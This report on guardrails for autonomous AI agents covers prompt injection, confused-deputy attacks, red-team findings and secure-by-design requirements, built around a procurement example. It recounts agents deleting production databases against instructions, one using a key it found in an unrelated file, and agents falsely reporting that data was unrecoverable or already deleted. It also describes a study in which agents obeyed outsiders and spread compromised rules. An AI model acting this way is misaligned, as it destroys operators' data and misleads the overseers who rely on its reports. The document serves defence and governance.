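# Organisational guardrails for autonomous AI agents

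## What is an AI agent, and why do ordinary controls not fit it?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies and government bodies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work such as paying invoices. This work requires access to an organisation's data and systems, and sometimes to its money, so the organisation has to decide what the agent may do with that access. A guardrail is any rule or mechanism that limits what an agent may do, whether a written policy or running software. Many of the controls that organisations already have for employees and conventional software also work for agents, but others fit badly because of how agents operate.

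Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that experts have no agreed definition of an AI agent. It instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set.

### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. An LLM cannot open a file or send an email on its own. It needs tools, which are ordinary programs that the model can call by name. One tool might search a database, and another might make a payment. An agent also uses data sources, such as an inbox or a folder of contracts, and memory, where it keeps notes between steps and between tasks. These parts work together in a planning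 loop. The model generates a proposed action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, repeating until the task ends.

An agent differs from a chatbot mainly because it works in a loop. A plain model answers a query in one pass, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts it, while an agent acts, observes what happened and adjusts. A person can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent may act on a bad answer, for example by making a payment, before anyone has checked it.

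Conventional automation also acts without a person, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An ordinary invoice program reads the amount from a certain field and stops with an error if the field is empty. An agent can find the amount halfway down a chatty email from a supplier, and this flexibility is much of the reason for using one. According to IMDA, though, most agents in businesses are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some freedom for the model.

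### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a company has a procurement agent that reads supplier email, updates vendor records and makes about 1,000 payments a month. Each payment can be up to 5,000 dollars without anyone's approval, so up to about 5 million dollars a month could leave the company without human review. A furniture supplier emails an invoice for 3,200 dollars.

1. The email triggers the agent. The software around the model assembles one long text from the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored notes about this supplier and the email itself.
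2. The model receives this text and produces a request to search for the matching purchase order.
3. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model receives the longer text and requests the supplier's vendor record.
4. The amounts match, but the invoice gives a new bank account. Nobody programmed what happens next. The model might request a change to the record, write back to the supplier with a question, or pass the case to an employee.
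5. Suppose it changes the record. It then requests a payment of 3,200 dollars, which is under the limit, and the money goes out.
6. The agent confirms the payment by email and stores a note about the new account for next time. The company's systems log each action under the agent's name.

The supplier may really have changed banks, but fake requests to change bank details are a common form of invoice fraud. If this request was fake, the company has sent the payment to a fraudster.

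### Why familiar controls fit badly

Before releasing conventional software, engineers give it known inputs and check that it produces the expected outputs. This method is much less useful for agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, even though nobody has changed the system, because the model's output varies.

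Part of the variation comes from a setting that makes models choose their words somewhat at random, but turning it down does not eliminate the variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task, with the randomness set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and they tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order from run to run. Small rounding differences and the load on the servers can be enough to change what an agent does. In one of the two test sets, which simulated customer service with refunds and booking changes, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model. The most recent models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

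A smaller experiment shows more clearly what varies between runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 19 office-type tasks to six models, now rather old, and repeated each task ten times. The average consistency score for tool use was 0.87, where 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order. The details that the agents entered into those tools overlapped less, at 0.69. Differences in the details did not predict failure, but differences in the choice and order of tools did. The half of the cases with more consistent tool use had a success rate of 90.2 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for the other half. This is only partly reassuring for a procurement agent, because the details that varied in the experiment were things like search phrases and date formats, whereas the details in a payment are the amount and the account number.

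Good average performance is also less reassuring at high volume. If the procurement agent handled 99 percent of its payments correctly, it would still get about ten wrong every month, and testing in advance would not reveal which ones.

The supplier's email causes a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Engineers can stop SQL injection because database software can keep commands and data strictly apart. An LLM has no such separation, so it receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one run of text and predicts what should come next. Developers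 can train a model to favour some parts of the text over others, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will fully fix the problem.

Some attacks do not need an instruction. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. This is a factual claim that may be true. An agent that believes such claims is open to fraud, but one that ignores them will also ignore genuine approvals. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without blocking some legitimate requests. They also tested two programs that screen text for prompt injection, and both did about as well as guessing at picking out emails that asserted an authority the user had not granted. The argument assumes that the agent has no independent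 way to check the claim, but a company can sometimes provide one, for instance by having an employee call the phone number already on file.

A related weakness of permissions is that they usually cover one action at a time. The procurement agent may read supplier email, change a bank account in a vendor record and pay an invoice of 3,200 dollars. Each action is part of its job and harmless alone, but in the wrong sequence they can send the company's money to a stranger. The payment limit has the same gap, since it would stop one payment of 20,000 dollars but allow five of 4,000. Harmful sequences can also occur without an attacker. IMDA describes a supply chain agent that starts from an invented stock figure and then orders far too much or too little.

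After a loss, investigators check the logs. For the fraudulent invoice, the logs would accurately show that the agent's account opened the email, changed the record and made the payment. But unless the company also kept the text that the model received, investigators would find no sign that an outsider had steered the agent.

### The Five Eyes procurement scenario

Several of these problems occur together in a hypothetical scenario from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and partners from the other "Five Eyes" intelligence allies (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). An organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and communication with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Over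 time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and the organisation considers low-risk. This gives the attacker the agent's access, including the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions trigger no alerts, and because they run under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

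The agencies call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less access manipulates into using its greater access for them. N. Hardy used the term in the title of a 1988 paper, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its study of the same failure in agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the case where the manipulator is a legitimate user. Under its definition, an agent is a confused deputy if, at a user's request, it opens a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, an employee without access to the salary database asks an agent that has access, and the agent answers. Engineers can repair this kind of flaw in conventional software, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and recommends planning for the deputy to be fooled some of the time.

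The standard way to limit the damage is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The organisation in the scenario gave more access than was needed, and for longer. Under least privilege, the agent could not have edited contracts if its job was to pay invoices, and the minor tool would not have come with access to the payment system. But a procurement agent has to be able to make payments, so anyone who takes control of it can still misdirect them, however carefully the company restricts its other access.

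### Three kinds of guardrail

One option developers use is to train the model itself to resist manipulation, for example by teaching it to give trusted instructions more weight than other text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such training reduces the risk of prompt injection without eliminating it. It can also backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open model from Meta with a version that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. When the models worked as email assistants and the user asked only for a summary, the original model sent a reply anyway in about half of the cases, and the trained version did so in more than 85 percent. This was one pair of models in one type of task, but it suggests that training against familiar attacks does not necessarily teach a model to do only what its user wants.

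A company can also write its rules into the prompt, the text that the model receives. A rule such as "Never pay more than 5,000 dollars without approval" takes a minute to add and often works. However, the model receives the rule in the same stream of text as the supplier's email, and IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" guardrails of this kind.

A hard control is a guardrail that software outside the model enforces and that the model cannot override. For example, a payment system can reject every request above 5,000 dollars from the agent's account, whatever the model has read and however it has interpreted it. Both IMDA and David C recommend relying on such controls where possible, especially for actions with serious consequences. But a hard control blocks only what its rule covers, so the same payment system would still send 4,900 dollars to the wrong account. For risks that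 are hard to capture in a fixed rule, such as harmful content, IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards may work better.

The organisation that uses the agent does not control all of these. A company that buys its procurement agent usually depends on one firm that trained the model and another that built the product around it. It has little or no say over the training, but it can normally add some instructions to the vendor's. It has the most control over its own systems, where it decides which accounts the agent gets, what those accounts can open and what the payment system will accept. It needs the vendor's help for controls inside the product. IMDA advises buyers to ask for features such as narrowly limited access keys and logs of tool use, and to consider another product or give the agent less to do if these are missing.

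Somebody still has to decide whether the limit should be 5,000 dollars or 500, which depends on how much loss the company will tolerate. Organisations mostly settle such questions with arrangements that predate agents. A security framework is a set of practices for protecting computer systems, such as controlling who can log in and responding to break-ins. A risk framework is a method for working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then deciding which risks to reduce and which to accept. A governance committee is a standing group from several departments that sets and reviews the rules for agents; for the procurement agent, it might include finance, purchasing, security and legal staff. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline,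 because AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as other software and face many of the same threats.

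## What has gone wrong, and how prepared are organisations?

The best-documented failures of deployed agents are accidents in which an agent with broad access deleted data that its operator needed. Security agencies worry about a wider range of problems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories, and the procurement agent could run into all of them:

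- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, as in the Five Eyes procurement scenario, or from an attacker taking over its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the agent up. The payment system might check the agent's permissions only when it starts up each morning. If a manager withdrew a permission at noon, the agent could keep using it until the next day.
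- Behaviour risks come from what the agent does with its access. The agencies give the example of an agent with the goal of keeping a system running, which might switch off security updates because they require a restart. A procurement agent with orders to clear its backlog might split an invoice for 8,000 dollars into two payments of 4,000, since neither needs approval.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. If the procurement agent stores a wrong account number, another agent that handles refunds may copy the error without checking it.
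- Accountability risks concern whether anyone can work out what happened and who answers for it. The logs might show a payment under the agent's name but not which employee's request led to it.

### Agents that destroyed data

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was trying out the agent and posting about it publicly. He had built an app entirely on Replit over nine days, with its database on the same platform, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent could therefore reach the live data as well as the code.

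Fortune (2025) reports that the database Replit's agent deleted held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent not to change code without permission. The freeze apparently existed only as an instruction to the agent, since no software blocked the deletion. Technically blocking the agent from changing the live database would have prevented the loss, as would giving it a separate copy of the data to work on.

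The agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. However, The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also covers database changes. Replit recovered the data, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced new safeguards.

A more damaging failure hit PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company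 that hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent did not have a key for this task, but it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent later said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It deleted the live data within nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The most recent other backup was three months old.

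The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

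Cursor, in its standing instructions, and PocketOS, in its project rules, had both told the agent to avoid destructive actions. The rule the agent quoted afterwards covered commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not strictly apply to a storage volume, although its purpose was clear enough. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

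Railway already had a suitable limit, but only in the dashboard that people use, which held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The interface that programs use carried out the same deletions immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too, according to a company statement quoted by Tom's Hardware.

The two companies disagree about the key. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a key to certain operations. According to a summary of *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the agent used a key covering the whole account, and Abdelwahab wants to make it easier to choose the right scope. This implies that narrower keys existed. In either case, the agent had far more access than its task needed, and nobody at PocketOS knew.

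Crane also describes an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a software limit failed. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as restricting an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A user told the agent not to run anything, and it acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. In the same incident, it deleted files and shut down running programs. A Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its restrictions. Crane was angry with Cursor when he wrote this, and his summary is second-hand, but the case matters to anyone who relies on hard controls, because they are software and can have bugs.

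Press reports describe other accidents in less detail. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had given the agent unlimited permissions, and backups restored only part of the data. Separate credentials for the test and live systems would have made this mistake harmless. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a TV show's finished season and months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Individual developers have reported similar losses, including 48,000 files that Claude Code allegedly deleted (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

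The damage from these accidents depended more on the quality of the backups than on the agent's mistake. Lemkin lost a whole database and recovered it, while PocketOS had to resume work from a three-month-old copy. The need for good backups has long been understood in computing, but agents make it more urgent because an agent can destroy a lot of data in seconds and may also have access to the backups.

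Models have also broken into other companies' systems, but the cases in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) occurred while developers were testing the models.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

None of these accidents involved an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined deliberate misuse by inviting 20 AI researchers to interact with six agents for two weeks and try to break them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with long-term memory, an email account and access to a chat server. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both.

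Each agent had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it. Everyone else was a "non-owner", with no right to give it orders. The agents had very few limits and could run any command on their machines, use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. Of the paper's eleven cases, ten are failures of some kind and one mainly shows two agents cooperating.

In five cases, an agent served the wrong person:

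- Agents carried out most requests from non-owners, as long as the requests did not look obviously harmful. One handed over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which had anything to do with the person asking.
- An agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email but later disclosed it anyway, along with a bank account number and medical details.
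- An agent recognised an impostor who posed as its owner in one conversation but accepted the same impostor in another. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.
- A non-owner gained lasting influence over the rules that an agent followed. The agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the chat server and shared the compromised rules with another agent without anyone asking it to.
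- An agent emailed a false and damaging accusation against a (fictional) person to everyone on its contact list. The researchers ran this case after the two weeks had ended.

The same agent overreacted in two more cases. In the first, a non-owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually wiped its entire local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still on the provider's server. In the second case, the agent had named researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy it offered. The agent went on to delete names from its memory, show internal files and promise to leave the server, until its owner told it to stay.

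Agents wasted resources in two cases. In one, a pair of agents exchanged messages for at least nine days because nobody had told them when to stop. They used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which costs very little, but they also started background programs with no end point. In a separate test, an agent kept an ever-growing file on someone other than its owner, and the owner's email server ran out of storage and stopped working without any warning from the agent.

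Another failure came from the model's provider. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when its owner asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong media owner. If a company's agent stopped halfway through a task for a similar reason, the company might never learn why. In a cooperative case, one agent taught another how to download research papers, and the two worked around differences between their machines.

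Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of agents failing, not for how often they fail, and acknowledge that they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also describe five failed attacks, including one in which an agent refused more than 14 variations of the same kind of manipulation. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study therefore shows that these failures can happen with capable models, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely they are.

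The loose setup also limits what a company can conclude. Least privilege would have prevented some of the damage, since an agent that cannot change its email settings cannot wipe them, but it would not have stopped agents from obeying outsiders. Most people who write to a procurement agent are outsiders, and the agent has to act on some of what they send.

### Where the public record is thin

Most of the cases fit more than one of the five risk categories. In the PocketOS case, a key had too many permissions, the backups were stored in a bad place, and the agent acted on an assumption. The deletion would have done much less damage if any one of these three problems had been avoided.

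| Risk category | Deployed agents | Live laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | PocketOS: a key for web addresses also allowed deletions. TV production: access to the server with the finished edit. Claude Opus 5: unlimited permissions | Obeying non-owners; disclosing private data; accepting an impostor |
| Design and configuration | Replit: no software enforced the freeze. PocketOS: immediate deletion, with backups in the same volume. Cursor: a bug in Plan Mode | No limit on stored files |
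| Behaviour | Replit: deletion despite orders. PocketOS: a destructive fix that nobody had requested. Claude Opus 5: confusion of live and test data | Wiping the email setup; giving in to escalating demands; following an outsider's rules |
| Structure | No clear case | Endless exchange between agents; spread of compromised rules and a false accusation; interference by the model's provider |
| Accountability | Replit: a false statement that recovery was impossible | A report that an email was gone when it was not |

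*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) found a similar overlap in a larger set of documented failures. It distinguishes four levels at which control can fail: the single agent, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and an organisation's whole fleet of agents. By its count, 82 percent of the failures involved more than one level. The researchers defined the levels and sorted the failures themselves, so another team might get a different figure.

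Almost no structural failures have been recorded in deployed agents, possibly because few organisations run many connected agents yet. An error that passes from one agent to another is also harder to notice than a missing database, and harder to explain in a post.

Evidence on accountability is also thin, and some of it is unreliable. Crane published the agent's explanation of the deletion as a "confession", but the same model wrote it afterwards, and such explanations can be wrong. Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that he could not recover his data, and the laboratory agent reported a deletion as successful when it had failed. The incident reports also contain little about who in the organisation was accountable for the agent, or whether anyone had formally accepted the risk.

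We can also learn little about attacks or money from the deployed cases, because all of them are accidents and most involve coding agents. A larger collection, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases of harm by agents but excludes attacks. Cyera sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in a high count. Fraud like that in the Five Eyes procurement scenario may be more common than the few public cases suggest. A company that paid a fraudster through its agent could easily record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and would have little reason to publish the details.

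### How prepared organisations are

Surveys suggest that companies are using agents cautiously and that few feel ready for the risks. The IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research surveyed 500 enterprises worldwide for a report published in 2026. According to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), 16 percent had deployed agents throughout the enterprise. Almost 60 percent said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16 percent thought their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents, and just 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

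The companies assessed themselves, and a company that has never had an incident may not know how it would cope. Infosys also earns money by helping companies adopt new technology. The low figure for data access is not necessarily bad news, because reluctance to open up sensitive data is consistent with advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The procurement agent would be hard to reconcile with this advice because it can pay out 5 million dollars a month.

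The share of organisations with a working governance model is less certain. Telukunta and colleagues write that only about one in five enterprises has a mature model for governing autonomous agents. They attribute this figure to industry surveys but don't give the sample, date or sponsor, or define "mature". The figure is plausible given the Infosys results, but it is weak evidence.

Their own assessment looks even worse, because all 35 public deployments they scored fell in the lowest of five maturity bands. However, they worked from public information, and companies do not usually publish their internal controls. Their index also gives the most weight to a deployment's weakest level. One of the four levels is the control of interacting groups of agents, and none of the 22 products they examined fully covered it, so low scores were likely from the start.

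Good figures are harder to find on whether an organisation has a complete agent register (a list of its agents with their owners, permissions and approvals) and whether it can stop an agent that misbehaves. These basic capabilities matter more in an emergency than a general feeling of readiness. The procurement agent makes around 50 payments on a working day, worth up to 250,000 dollars. If finance staff notice a fraudulent payment in the morning but don't find out who can suspend the agent until evening, most of that day's payments will still go out.

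### Security rules in instruction files

Software projects show more directly what rules people write for agents, because many projects publish them. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 percent of 128,000 projects had adopted coding agents. It also cites a finding that 90.6 percent of the code repositories set up for such agents include an instruction file, which gives the agent standing guidance.

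*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public code repositories. Two people marked which of 16 subjects each file in a random sample of 332 covered, and a third settled their disagreements. About 49 of the sampled files covered security (14.5 percent in the study's first version and 14.8 percent in a later one), while 75.9 percent covered testing and 70.8 percent covered details of how to write the code. Given the sample size, the share covering security across all 2,303 files could be three or four percentage points higher or lower.

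Some later descriptions claim more than the study measured. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) says that only 14.5 percent of the files specify "governance and security constraints", but the study had no category for governance. Its security category covered security considerations, vulnerabilities and good practice for the system under development. A file that told the agent to write code that checks passwords properly would count, even if it placed no limit on the agent itself. Instructions about the agent's role and behaviour had a separate category, which appeared in 24.1 percent of files.

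The other 85 percent of projects may still limit their agents in other ways. A project can restrict an agent's permissions, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it cannot normally leave, without mentioning either in the instruction file. The sample came from public projects, many of them open-source, so it provides little evidence about banks or government departments, and none about agents that pay invoices.

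A security rule in the file does not mean that a project is safe, either. PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, but they did not save its database. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines whether Claude Code has a built-in control, such as a permission or a sandbox setting, that could enforce each of the security rules developers have written for it.

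## What does secure by design require of an agent?

Secure by design means building security requirements into a system from the start instead of adding them after release. Done well, this reveals gaps like the one at PocketOS before the system goes live. PocketOS had told its coding agent to avoid destructive actions, but its hosting company's system would carry out a deletion for anyone with the right key.

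Two principles of secure by design, least privilege and fail-safe defaults, have been standard advice since the 1970s. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that nobody has specifically allowed. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad began promoting the approach under the name "secure by design" to get software makers to take responsibility for the security of their products, rather than leave customers to deal with the weaknesses. With agents, customers keep more of that responsibility, because they decide which accounts and data the agent can use.

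### Two statements for agents

Two documents apply the approach to agents. The shorter one, which CoSAI (2025) published in July 2025, consists of three principles. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with more than 45 partner organisations at the time. Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among its sponsors. The principles are that agents should be:

- Human-governed and accountable. People set the boundaries of the agent's authority to match the risk they are willing to take. The model's maker, the agent's developer, the service operator and the user agree on who answers for what before anyone chooses a model.
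- Bounded and resilient. The agent gets only the data, tools and computing capacity that its purpose requires, and its designers decide in advance how it should fail.
- Transparent and verifiable. The organisation knows where its models, tools and data came from, and it keeps detailed records of what the agent received, planned and did.

CoSAI treats human control as the goal and the other two principles as ways to reach it.

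The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published the longer document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026. It contains dozens of recommended practices for four stages of an agent's life:

- In design, developers give each agent its own identity, separate agents that have different functions, and build in points where a person can watch, interrupt or approve the work.
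- In development, they run the agent in a sandbox and attack it on purpose. They also vary its tools, its model and its level of autonomy to see how its behaviour changes.
- In deployment, the organisation works out who might attack the agent and how. It starts with little access and autonomy, and extends them as it gains experience.
- In operation, it monitors the agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, requires human approval for high-impact actions, and regularly tests whether the agent can get around its safeguards.

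An appendix lists ordinary security measures that an organisation should have before it deploys any agent, such as encryption and an incident response plan that staff have practised.

The documents overlap considerably but differ in their priorities. CoSAI wants to keep agents fast. It warns that frequent human approval slows them down and tires reviewers, until the checks become "security theater". The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. They also suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. The difference is unsurprising, since several of CoSAI's sponsors sell AI products, while the agencies do not bear the cost of slower business processes. Neither document offers evidence that organisations following its advice have fewer incidents.

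### From a principle to a requirement

An engineer cannot test whether an agent is "bounded". An organisation can make this principle testable by listing what the agent can reach, working out the threats, choosing a limit for each serious threat, and writing each limit precisely enough that a test can show whether it holds.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three terms. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

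The reachable surface of the procurement agent includes its inbox, the purchase orders, the vendor records, the payment system and anyone with an email address. It also includes every key the agent could find, even one nobody meant it to use, such as the key that PocketOS's agent found. The maximum completed effect is larger than a single payment of 5,000 dollars, because nothing limits the number of payments. The agent makes 1,000 a month in normal business, but a manipulated agent could make far more before somebody noticed.

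The agencies recommend two public catalogues of threats. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, an open community of security specialists. More than 100 experts contributed to it (OWASP, 2025). Each of the ten risks could affect the procurement agent.

| OWASP risk | How it might affect the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Text in a supplier's email redirects the agent's work |
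| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses its payment tool to renew a contract |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone with a stolen key makes payments in the agent's name |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to a currency converter contains malicious code |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program that arrived as an attachment |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier affects payments for months |
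| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from another agent clears an invoice |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A wrong account number spreads to the refunds agent |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished summary persuades an employee to approve a bad payment |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals failed payments to meet a target |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives a known case for six of its ten risks. It gives none for forged messages between agents or for cascading failures, which fits the lack of structural failures in the public record. It classifies the Replit deletion under rogue agents. The deletion could also count as tool misuse, and the choice matters because "rogue" suggests a fault in the model rather than a missing hard control.

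A newer OWASP list covers LLM applications in general. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency (giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs) now ranks third. Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity says expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

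The other catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, lists attack techniques against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes updates every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Users can now also filter the techniques by maturity.

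Because ATLAS divides attacks into steps, a team can look for a step that many attacks share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Payment fraud has a chokepoint too. An outsider might deceive the procurement agent in many ways, but to profit from a payment they need the money to arrive in an account they control.

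The catalogues are incomplete. The agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications focus on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's agentic list and the monthly ATLAS updates should narrow this gap. But some threats come from a company's own rules, and no general catalogue will contain them. For example, an agent has a reason to split an $8,000 invoice only if the company requires approval for invoices above $5,000.

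The main decision about a limit is where to put it. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which for payments means the payment system. The company could write "The agent must detect fraudulent changes of bank details" or "The payment system refuses any payment from the agent to a bank account that no employee has confirmed." The second version is much easier to test because the result doesn't depend on the model. A tester uses the agent's account to request a one-dollar payment to an unconfirmed bank account, and the requirement has failed if the money goes out.

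Testing the first version would take hundreds of trials with different emails and would produce only an estimated failure rate. Even 300 correct answers in a row would be consistent with a true failure rate of 1 percent. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of fraud in the test, and fraudsters can change their approach. The trials are still worth running because they show how often the company depends on the hard control.

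### What the requirements should cover

The company should first define the agent's purpose and the actions it must never take, which the agencies call "do-not-do" rules. An example from OpenAI shows why permissions alone are not enough. An invoice agent detects that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be acceptable, but renewing means entering into a contract, which was never part of the agent's task. A written rule against new commitments would help. A payment system that accepts payments only against approved purchase orders would stop the renewal even if the agent broke the rule.

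An agent's permissions should be as narrow as its purpose allows. The agencies recommend access keys that expire when the job is finished, and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) goes further and recommends that permissions follow the current request, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files. Similarly, the procurement agent does not need access to payments while it is reading an invoice. Once the invoice matches an order, the surrounding software could grant access for that payment only. This works only if systems can recognise each agent, which identity standards are meant to make possible.

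Isolation limits how far a problem can spread. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that nobody has properly reviewed. An attacker compromises the component and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Barriers between the agents would have confined the attack to customer support. The company could similarly isolate parts of the procurement agent. One part would read email on a machine with no connection to the payment system, and pass on only the invoice number, the amount and the account number. Those three fields leave no room for a planted instruction, although a false account number would still get through.

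The same scenario shows why organisations need to vet tools and suppliers. Attackers may publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a trusted one. An honest supplier can also make a configuration error, and some tools download further code while they run. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies note that they pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The agencies therefore recommend standard, neutral descriptions and a list of approved tools and versions, with everything else blocked. Buyers should also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. CoSAI extends the checks to the model, the data that shaped it and the agent's standing instructions, and wants organisations to verify continuously that the system in use is the one they approved.

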